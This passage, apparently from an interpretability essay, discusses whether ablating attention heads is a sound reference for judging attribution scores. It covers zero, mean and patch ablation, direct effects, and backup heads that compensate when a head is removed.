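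This explains why ablating the toy model's layer 2 head had effects of 0.33, 0.08 and 1.00. Replacing the head's output with zero moves it 33 percent of the way from its output on "key" to its output on "keys". Replacing it with the assumed average moves it 8 percent of the way, and patching in the output from "keys" moves it all the way. In the toy model, the effect is proportional to this distance, so the three values don't reflect different degrees of importance. In a real model the effect may not be proportional, especially beyond the range of normal activations, and a single ablation can't show whether it is.

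### Is ablation the right reference?

Ablation measures the causal effect of one particular change on one set of inputs, while the rest of the model can change in response. McGrath and colleagues show that the direct effect is also causal, because it results from making the same change with all other components held at their original values. In most layers of their model, the direct effect and the ablation effect were poorly correlated. Rushing and Nanda ask what the true effect of a head would be if its direct effect were large but the model compensated perfectly for its ablation. The head could count as irrelevant, or as important but backed up by other components, and collecting more data wouldn't settle which.

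A mismatch with an ablation counts against a score only if the score was supposed to predict the effect of that ablation. Attention-times-gradient predicts the effect of zeroing an attention link. Rollout doesn't predict any effect on the output, but its users assume one when they read a high score as a sign that a word mattered.

The reply is that this reading needs testing, and another attribution score can't test it. Kadem and Zheng accept that ablation creates unusual states and shows only that a model needs a head, not that the head is enough for the task. They still regard it as the best available evidence, because a claim that a head drives a behavior implies a prediction about what happens without the head, and that prediction can be wrong. Intervention also exposed most of the problems with ablation. Researchers found backup heads by removing the primary ones, and measured the role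 of normalization by ablating heads and tracking what changed in the final logits.

Rushing and Nanda also defend ablation for researchers who only want to know which components belong to a circuit. They argue that importance is so unevenly spread that an ablation can considerably understate a head's importance without pushing it out of the top group. This argument holds on ordinary text, where repair is usually partial. It is weaker on narrow tasks such as the name task, where removing all three name movers reduces the model's preference for the right name by only 11 percent.
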